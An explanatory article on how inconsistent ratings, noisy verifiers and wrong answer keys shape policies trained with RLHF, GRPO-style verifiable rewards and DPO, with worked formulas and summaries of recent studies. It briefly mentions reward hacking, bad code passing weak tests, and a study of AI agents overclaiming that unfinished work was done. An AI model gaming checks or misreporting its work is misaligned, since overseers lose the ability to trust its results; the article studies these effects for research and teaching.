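# How inconsistent reward models and contradictory feedback on the same action affect the learned policy

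## What it means to rate one action both good and bad

Developers build most chatbots by first training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, then adjusting it with feedback. People, other AI models or automatic tests judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that did well more common. But the same answer often earns contradictory judgements. It can please one rater and annoy the next, or pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. After training, the model may give that answer more often, less often or about as often as before, depending on where the contradiction comes from and how the training method turns judgements into changes in the model.

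### Policies, responses and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called a reward. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, where the policy decides whether to switch the heater on at a given temperature and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, and an action is a response, meaning one complete answer to a prompt. The model might give one response a probability of 50%, another 30%, and spread the rest over thousands of others, and training changes these probabilities.

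A reward is a number representing how good an action was. A thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, but for most questions people ask a chatbot, no instrument measures how good the answer is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore describes text generation as a decision problem without a reward function, which developers have to supply from data.

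They usually fill it in with a reward model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to output one score for any prompt and response, so that the scores predict the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

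P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. Zero therefore has no special meaning on a reward model's scale, and a positive score does not by itself mean that an action is good.

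For this reason, training algorithms generally work with the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 3 has a negative advantage if the policy's responses average 4. Lambert explains that training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Because the reward is only an imperfect stand-in for what people want, developers also limit how far training can go in pursuit of it. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and subtract a penalty for leaving it. Training then maximises

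average reward − β × (distance from the reference policy)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A large β (beta) keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small β lets it move far.

### Three ways to train on verdicts

A verdict here is one positive or negative judgement of a response by a person, a reward model or a test. Verdicts reach the policy by three main routes, which developers of current models usually combine over several rounds.

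Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy using a reward model's scores. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI trained the reward model on human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The policy then wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm raised or lowered their probabilities. The reward model combines contradictory human judgments into one score before they affect the policy, but it can also add inconsistencies of its own.

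Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. When the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, for example, a short program gives a reward of 1 if it finds the answer 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the program on test cases. DeepSeek's R1 model made this method popular in 2025. Such a check seldom contradicts itself, but it can still be wrong. It can fail to reward a good response (a false negative), such as a correct answer in a format the checking program doesn't recognize, or reward a bad one (a false positive), such as faulty code that passes an inadequate set of tests.

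Direct training on pairwise comparisons needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated responses. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Developers take a stored set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and train the policy to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, using the reference policy as the baseline for both. If the set contains the same pair twice with opposite choices, both copies affect the policy directly, and standard DPO gives them equal weight.

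### Five sources of opposite verdicts

A contested response is one that receives both positive and negative verdicts in training. At least five different things can produce one.

A single judge may rate the same action differently by chance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who saw the same exchange three times, a user typing "Hello" and a chatbot offering to help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The language models that often stand in for human raters are inconsistent too. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, using the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness, and then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score shifted by only about a point between the first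 two runs, because 56 prompts moved in one model's favour and 49 in the other's. Close calls changed most often. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had called exactly even, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins.

AI judges vary widely in how often they give the same verdict when they judge the same case again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted leaving work unfinished, and its eight verdicts on each case were unanimous in 91.1% of 774 cases. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show that newer judges are more consistent. Deciding whether an agent admitted something is probably easier than deciding which of two good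 answers is better.

Judges may disagree with each other even when each is consistent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot that mentions a grant for low-income students. Students who need the grant rate the information highly, while richer students would rather read something else. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats one judge's consistency and the agreement between judges as separate properties. In Yorke's results, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than with other models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, it scored 0.763 against its own reruns. In an earlier set of runs, it scored 0.549 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.435 against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

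The same judge may rate a request differently when its wording changes. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request that meant much the same in different technical language. Across three such pairs of prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. An AI judge is also sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, and also dropped some other instructions, 41.6% of outcomes changed, most of them to ties.

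An action may be rated both good and bad when raters apply different criteria. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock gets a high rating from someone judging harmlessness and a low one from someone judging helpfulness. A widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains comparisons of both kinds. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that developers who train one reward model on the whole dataset leave out which criterion applied to each comparison.

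Standards may also change over time. A company might tell its raters to reward thorough answers in spring, then to mark the same answers down as padded in autumn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists this "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data. Lambert notes that drift can happen within a single session, as a rater works through many examples.

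Siththaranjan and colleagues group most of these cases under the name hidden context, which covers anything that affects a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the criterion or the date. The effect on a policy depends at least as much on whether the inconsistency is random or systematic. It is random if verdicts flip by chance, independently of any other feature of the response, and systematic if they flip with something the policy can learn, such as a keyword or a turn of phrase. Wavering is normally random and a reaction to wording is systematic, while disagreement, conflicting criteria and changing standards can be either. If two groups of raters with different tastes judge the same mixture of prompts, their disagreement is effectively random for the policy. If one group rates mostly medical questions and the other mostly jokes, the policy can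 learn from the topic which group's taste is likely to apply.

Apparent wavering can also lean in one direction. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that averaged about 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. The scale may explain part of this gap, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Still, the gap is a reason to check whether flips cancel out rather than assume they do.

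### Contradiction is not the same as error

Contradictory ratings don't always involve an error, and errors can occur without contradiction. When two judges rate whether an answer is correct, though, opposite verdicts show that at least one of them is wrong. For example, the primes below 20 sum to 77, so a judge who marks that answer incorrect is mistaken.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers three times each. They repeated exactly the same score on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect match), and they were too generous by about 23 and 10 points out of 100. The humans agreed closely with one another, so human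 disagreement does not explain the mismatch. These models are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may match human ratings much better, but repeating the question cannot expose a mistake that a judge makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem in a human rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and whose ratings are therefore stable but measure something other than what the developers intended.

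A rater can also give inconsistent scores when no single score is right. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange clearly different scores on different occasions. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, as with "Hello", and 14 to the rater forming an opinion on the spot. One person, for instance, gave a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" both 87 and 54. The reply can be seen as balanced or evasive, so neither score is a mistake. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task. These proportions are rough, because the sample is small and sorting the cases involved judgement. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally that a true reward function might not exist where quality is a matter of subjective and possibly inconsistent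 taste. In that case, no rating can be called a false positive or a false negative, and collecting more ratings gives a better estimate of average opinion rather than of a correct score.

When the same action is rated both good and bad, a training algorithm that receives only +1s and −1s cannot distinguish between a mistake, indifference and a real difference of values.

### One prompt, two responses

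Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and ten raters judge A. Six give it +1 and four give it −1, so its mean score is (6 − 4) / 10 = +0.2. Training moves the policy toward A if it raises A's probability, and away from A if it lowers it.

It might seem that a response with more positive than negative verdicts must gain. Whether it does depends on B. Suppose that the policy starts by giving each response a probability of 50%, and that ten raters judge B as well:

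| Verdicts on B | B's mean | Policy's average reward | A's advantage | Direction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positive, 2 negative | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | away |
| 6 positive, 4 negative | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | neither |
| 3 positive, 7 negative | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | toward |

The verdicts on A are the same in every row. With two responses, the starting probabilities affect the size of A's advantage but not its sign. If the policy already gave A 90%, the advantage in the top row would shrink from −0.2 to −0.04, but the policy would still move away from A. Here β also affects only how far the policy moves, not the direction.

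Pairwise training, however, uses the raters' choices between A and B, not A's score of +0.2. The number of people who like A does not determine how many prefer it to B. If the six who liked A liked B even more, and the four who disliked A liked B, A would lose all ten comparisons even though its mean score would still be +0.2.

Small changes in the verdicts matter most when A's reward is close to the average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures this sensitivity in reward models as the smallest change to the model's parameters that would flip the sign of a response's advantage. In the middle row of the table, one rater can determine which way training moves the policy. If one of A's six supporters switches to −1, A's mean falls to 0 and training moves the policy away from A. If one of the four critics switches to +1, the mean rises to +0.4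 and training moves the policy toward A.

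## How reinforcement learning averages opposite scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a response, the response receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly without first combining all the scores for that response. A positive score makes the response more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, so the net effect of conflicting scores is the sum of many small adjustments.

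### From a verdict to a change in probability

A language model turns internal scores called logits into probabilities. Real models do this word by word, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if each complete response has one logit, z. The probability of A is then

π(A) = e^(z_A) / (the sum of e^z over all responses)

so raising A's logit alone makes A more likely at the expense of everything else. Policy-gradient algorithms, the standard kind for language models, sample a response, receive a reward r, and change every logit by r times the slope of the logarithm of the sampled response's probability (times a small learning rate, left out here). For A's logit, that slope is 1 − π(A) if the policy produced A, and −π(A) if it produced something else.

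Suppose again that six in ten verdicts on A are +1 and the rest −1, and that the policy gives A and B 50% each. Suppose also that raters split evenly over B, so that B averages 0. One round of training then has four possible outcomes:

| Response and verdict | Chance | Change in A's logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30% | +0.5 |
| A, negative | 20% | −0.5 |
| B, positive | 25% | −0.5 |
| B, negative | 25% | +0.5 |

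Weighting each change by its chance gives 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.125 + 0.125 = +0.05. On average, A's logit rises.

The same sum works for any number of responses. Write r̄(A) for A's mean reward and V for the policy's average reward over all its responses. The rounds in which the policy produces A contribute π(A) × r̄(A), and the −π(A) term, which is present in every round, contributes −π(A) × V. Together:

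average change in A's logit = π(A) × (r̄(A) − V)

The term in brackets is A's advantage. In the example, V is +0.1, so A's advantage is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 and A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on average, as before. If B averages +0.5 instead, V is +0.35 and A's advantage is −0.15, so A's logit falls by 0.075 on average and training moves the policy away from A.

A's scores affect this formula only through their mean, because each change is proportional to the reward. Sixty scores of +1 and forty of −1 therefore produce the same average change as a hundred scores of +0.2. But a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.98, nearly five times the mean, so individual updates often go in the wrong direction and the average emerges only over many small updates. Most algorithms subtract an estimate of V from each reward before updating, which leaves the average change the same and usually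 makes individual changes less erratic.

### Which responses gain probability

A positive advantage always raises a response's probability when there are only two responses. With more than two, the factor π(A) in the formula can make another response's logit grow faster, so even the response with the largest positive advantage can become less probable.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect with three levels of true reward: 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. If the policy starts by giving the best response a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 30%, and 69 bad ones 1% each, the average reward is −0.44. The best response then has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. Each response's logit grows at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.014 for the best response and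 0.372 for the mediocre one. The average logit, weighted by probability, grows at 0.108. Since 0.014 is below that average, the best response becomes less likely at first, while the mediocre one comes to dominate.

The policy may then stay there for a long time. Once nearly all the probability is on one response, the average reward is almost equal to that response's reward, so there is little advantage to change the policy further. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. A contested response can easily be the mediocre one, since nine positive verdicts in ten give a mean of exactly 0.8.

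This is why a wrong score can help. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward drops to −0.98. Only the best response then has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start.

Other errors make almost no difference. If a response's mistaken reward is still below the policy's initial average reward, the response generally won't gain probability. It therefore hardly matters whether a bad answer scores −0.9 or −0.6, though an error of this kind does matter if the response is actually the best one. Errors about very improbable responses also have little effect in a limited training run, since the policy seldom produces them. The harmful errors give high scores to bad responses, or middling scores to bad responses that the policy already produces more often than the best one.

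Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting requirements. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the untrained model met one requirement much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the stricter reward. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

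The proofs assume exact averages, a single prompt and a simplified policy. They also show that when responses share parameters, as in any neural network, raising or lowering the logits of similar responses moves A's logit in the same direction. A response with contradictory scores can therefore become more likely because a similar response scores better. The effect of errors in a real system remains hard to predict. The team's measure of reward-model accuracy, which ignores errors likely to be harmless, usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 across 13 reward models.

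### Two older accounts of praise and criticism

Before language models, researchers who trained game-playing programs and robots with human feedback developed at least two alternatives to averaging opposite judgments.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed an algorithm called Advise, which treats "right" and "wrong" labels as evidence about whether an action is the best one, instead of as rewards. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and Δ the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

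C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7 and the running example's six labels against four, Δ is 2 and the probability that the action is right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. With 60 against 40, Δ is 20 and the probability that the action is wrong falls below one in ten million. The mean verdict is +0.2 in both cases, so adding labels in the same proportion doesn't change the advantage in the policy-gradient formula, but it does make the action more certain under Advise. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the probability is always 0.5. When C is below 0.5, praise counts as evidence against the action.

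The near certainty depends on assuming that every label is an independent attempt to report the same fact, which often isn't true for chatbots. If it were true, with C = 0.7, a right action should get about 70 "right" labels out of 100 and a wrong one about 30. A 60–40 split fits neither well and looks more like a difference of taste, with no correct answer.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, questioned the assumption that a trainer's feedback on an action stays the same as the learner improves. They found that people judged an action partly by how the learner was currently behaving. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's current behavior.

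On this reading, a trainer can praise a response and later criticise it without being inconsistent. Suppose response A is worth +0.2 and the policy's responses average +0.1. A is better than average, so the trainer praises it. Later the policy discovers better responses and its average rises to +0.5. A is now worse than average, so the trainer criticises it, even though their view of its worth hasn't changed. An algorithm that treated the two verdicts as fixed rewards of +1 and −1 would average them to zero and lose the information in both. COACH applies each verdict when it arrives, moving the policy first toward A and then away from it. Reusing stored feedback is therefore risky, because praise for an early response may no longer apply once the policy's average has risen above that response's value.

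### Random errors in group-based training

Many current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores each one. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three successes then have advantages of about +1.29, and the five failures have advantages of about −0.77. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

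Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker errs at random. In their model a response is either good or bad. The checker accepts good responses at the true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). Their central quantity is the difference, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate)

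A perfect checker has J = 1. One that accepts good and bad responses equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts bad responses more often than good ones has a negative J.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad response. Good responses earn J more reward than bad ones on average, and GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The average push on the logit for bad responses is therefore −p(1 − p) × J/σ. Converting a change in logit into a change in probability multiplies by p(1 − p) once more. With a learning rate η, the result is

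rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor on the right except J is positive as long as the policy gives both kinds of response, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, bad responses become rarer and accuracy rises. If J is zero, neither changes systematically. If J is negative, bad responses become more common until they dominate.

If a checker rejects 30% of correct responses and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, then J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. When the policy is right half the time, this checker accepts 45% of all responses, so the standard deviation of its scores, σ, is about 0.497, close to the 0.5 of a perfect checker. The policy therefore learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect checker.

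The slowdown grows as the policy improves. By the same equation, learning with this checker is at about 31% of full speed when the policy is wrong 10% of the time, and at about 11% when it is wrong 1% of the time. With a perfect checker, a nearly perfect policy's rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies each rare mistake. Random rejections keep the standard deviation high, so this magnification is lost. In the long run, ten times as much training divides the error rate by about 100 with a perfect checker, but only by about 10 if the checker makes false negatives.

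To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, flipping the outcomes of the tests at set rates. They used no penalty for leaving the reference policy (β = 0) and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages were:

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
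|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 are directly relevant to contested responses. In one, correct programs got negative verdicts 70% of the time, but the policy still moved toward them because incorrect programs never got a positive verdict. In the other, incorrect programs got positive verdicts 70% of the time, and the policy still moved away from them.

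The equation also explains the gap between those rows. If every problem is as hard as the average one, σ at the start of training is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with only false negatives. Accepted programs are rare and always correct when there are no false positives, but acceptance is weak evidence that a program is correct when the checker also passes most wrong programs.

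In the bottom row, a checker only slightly worse than chance almost destroyed the model's ability. The limit on response length may explain part of that fall. Failing models can produce longer responses, and the training software gives zero reward to responses that exceed the limit, which would have pushed J further below zero.

A positive J protects good responses as a group, but not each one individually. Rad and colleagues extend the model to problems with several correct solutions, all equally likely to receive a positive verdict. The solution that is most common at the start gains the most probability, and the others eventually fade. A correct but unusual solution can therefore lose probability even when there are no unfavourable verdicts.

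### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad and colleagues find that when J is positive, random errors delay learning but don't change where it ends, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". Their result holds for unlimited training with β = 0 and errors that depend only on whether a response is good. If the errors are systematic, their rates can change as the policy changes.

Noise does change the end point when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Training stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens only the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with clean rewards, though still above that of the reference policy. The size of the gap depends on the penalty's weight, β. Applying the paper's formula to a policy that starts at 50% accuracy,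 with the same checker as before (20% false positives and 30% false negatives), gives a final accuracy of about 76% with clean rewards and 62% with noisy ones when β = 2. When β = 0.1, both end above 99.9%.

In practice, noisy rewards often reduced accuracy substantially. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Its accuracy was 74.3% with clean rewards, 69.4% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and 48.4% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. The penalty probably explains only part of this drop, unless β was large. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of checker errors, that these experiments had a fixed training budget and did not use clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise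 by about 6 points.

More computing power doesn't necessarily make up the difference. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors when training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and the gap in accuracy persisted even with more responses per prompt. This is only an indirect test of "rate, not fate", because that claim concerns longer training, not more responses per prompt.

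### The dispute over how much noise training tolerates

The most optimistic results come from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and, for a randomly chosen share of the questions, inverted the reward for every response. Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a standard test. Its best score was 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards inverted for 40% of questions. When rewards were inverted for 50% of questions, training collapsed.

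Lv and colleagues suggest that the noise did little harm because wrong answers often contain sound reasoning that deserves a reward. A simpler explanation is that inverting 40% of rewards leaves Youden's index (J) positive, at 0.2. Inverting 50% brings it to zero.

How harmful the noise looks also depends on the baseline. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer, and the same model peaked at 70.2%. Most of the climb from 5% therefore needed no information about which answers were correct. The run with correct rewards peaked 5.6 points above this baseline, and the run with 40% inverted rewards peaked only 1.8 points above it. These are peak scores on one test, so the comparison is rough, but the noise looks much more harmful this way than when 72% is compared directly with 76%.

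Tolerance also varies with the model and the kind of noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% inversions, where J is 0.4 and, in theory, learning should only slow down. Lv and colleagues also expected that flipping the rewards of individual responses, instead of whole questions, would barely matter. But in a coding study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

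Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim of robustness on different grounds. An earlier paper, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained a model on maths problems whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong, and the model performed within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the "wrong" answer was right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

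They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 problems that remained. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct answer keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Averaged over several tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The contamination criticism applies to *Spurious Rewards* but not to the study by Lv and colleagues, who inverted rewards directly. Zhu and Kang's objection to that study is that real checkers don't make errors at random. For example, a checker with a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time.

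That difference largely reconciles the results, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. If the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts only those that match the wrong answer. J is then negative for that question whenever the policy sometimes gives the key's answer. Further attempts are scored the same way, so the errors don't cancel. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's data were also the model's own mistakes, which made them easy to reproduce. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones.

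A wrong key that the policy never matches does less damage. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key inactive. Every response gets zero reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Still, when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, its average score on six maths tests was 44.5% with a tenth of the keys inactive but 36.1% with half inactive.

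### Correcting the rewards

If someone knows the error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and El Mansouri and colleagues both adapt a formula from earlier work on mislabelled data:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

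If a checker has a 20% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to (1 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.6 and an observed reward of 0 to (0 − 0.2) / 0.5 = −0.4. A correct response then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes this correction by cancelling any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division or replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under clean rewards. In their test with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 74.3% it reached with clean rewards. With real reward models, whose error rates they estimated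 from a sample, the correction improved scores by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding.

These gains don't come from better information about any particular response, because El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts. In the version without division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the reference policy. This might also explain why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with lightly corrupted, corrected rewards but only 65.7% with clean ones. As J approaches zero, 1/J grows without limit and magnifies the random scatter along with the signal.

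Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, one can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the checker's rejections to a small second model. With real checkers, the improvement was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither kind of correction is designed for wrong answer keys, which affect particular questions that an average error rate doesn't identify. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data with half the keys wrong. Even when given the true error rate, it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Four other GRPO variants did no better, and all five ended 3.1% to 7.3% below training on correct keys.

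Repairing the keys has worked better. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples by hand in a widely used set of database questions, and models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected set. Yang and colleagues automate the repair by replacing a key with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and is becoming more frequent. With half the keys inactive, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method relies on the policy's most common answer being right, so if a policy consistently gives the same wrong answer, that answer could replace a correct key.

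## How contradictory comparisons shape preference-trained policies

When raters compare two responses instead of scoring them, training turns their votes into a target for how much more often the policy should give one response than the other. If six raters prefer response A and four prefer response B, the target ratio of A to B is far more lopsided than 60/40 at the settings developers commonly use.

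### From a split vote to a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A leads B by d points, a rater prefers A with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the raters preferred A, that means minimising

loss = −p × log(P) − (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is P − p. The loss therefore falls as d grows while P is below p, and rises once P is above p. The best fit is at P = p, which gives

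d = log(p / (1 − p))

An even split produces no gap. A 60/40 split produces a gap of 0.41, an 80/20 split 1.39, and a 99/1 split 4.6. Only the proportion matters, so 600 votes against 400 produce the same gap as 6 against 4.

The formula treats the size of the majority as a measure of how much better A is. But a 60/40 split can arise because every rater slightly prefers A and wavers, or because 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases. (With three or more responses, disagreement between raters also makes the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count.)

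### How a small penalty magnifies a majority

The policy that best balances these scores against the β penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the rescaling, and since e^d equals p / (1 − p),

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the same result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' proportions to a power between 10 and 100. If A and B start out equally likely, A's final probability is:

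| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split makes the minority's choice rare, and an 80/20 split almost eliminates it. A training run that stops early will fall short of these end points.

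Whether a policy should follow the majority nearly every time depends on why the raters disagreed. If they were trying to report a fact and sometimes made mistakes, it should. If they were choosing between two synonyms, an even mixture would have been fine, and the policy loses variety for no benefit. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. A policy that almost always tries the majority's technique will keep failing if the problem needs the other one.

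The learned policy also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose A starts at odds of 1 to 100 against B, a probability of about 1%. If 60% of raters prefer A, training at β = 0.1 multiplies those odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. This raises A's probability to about 37%, so B is still the more likely response. For A to overtake B, just over 61% of raters would have to prefer it at this β, or just over 51% at β = 0.01.

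As with averaged scores, when there are only two responses, neither β nor the starting odds can change whether training raises or lowers the odds of A. The multiplier is above one when more than half the raters prefer A and below one when fewer than half do.

### Opposite labels in direct preference optimization

DPO reaches the same target without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the best policy and runs it backwards. If a policy has changed a response's probability from π_ref(y) to π(y), the change implies a reward of β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), up to a constant that is the same for every response. Putting these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

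loss = −log(P), where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

and u is the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

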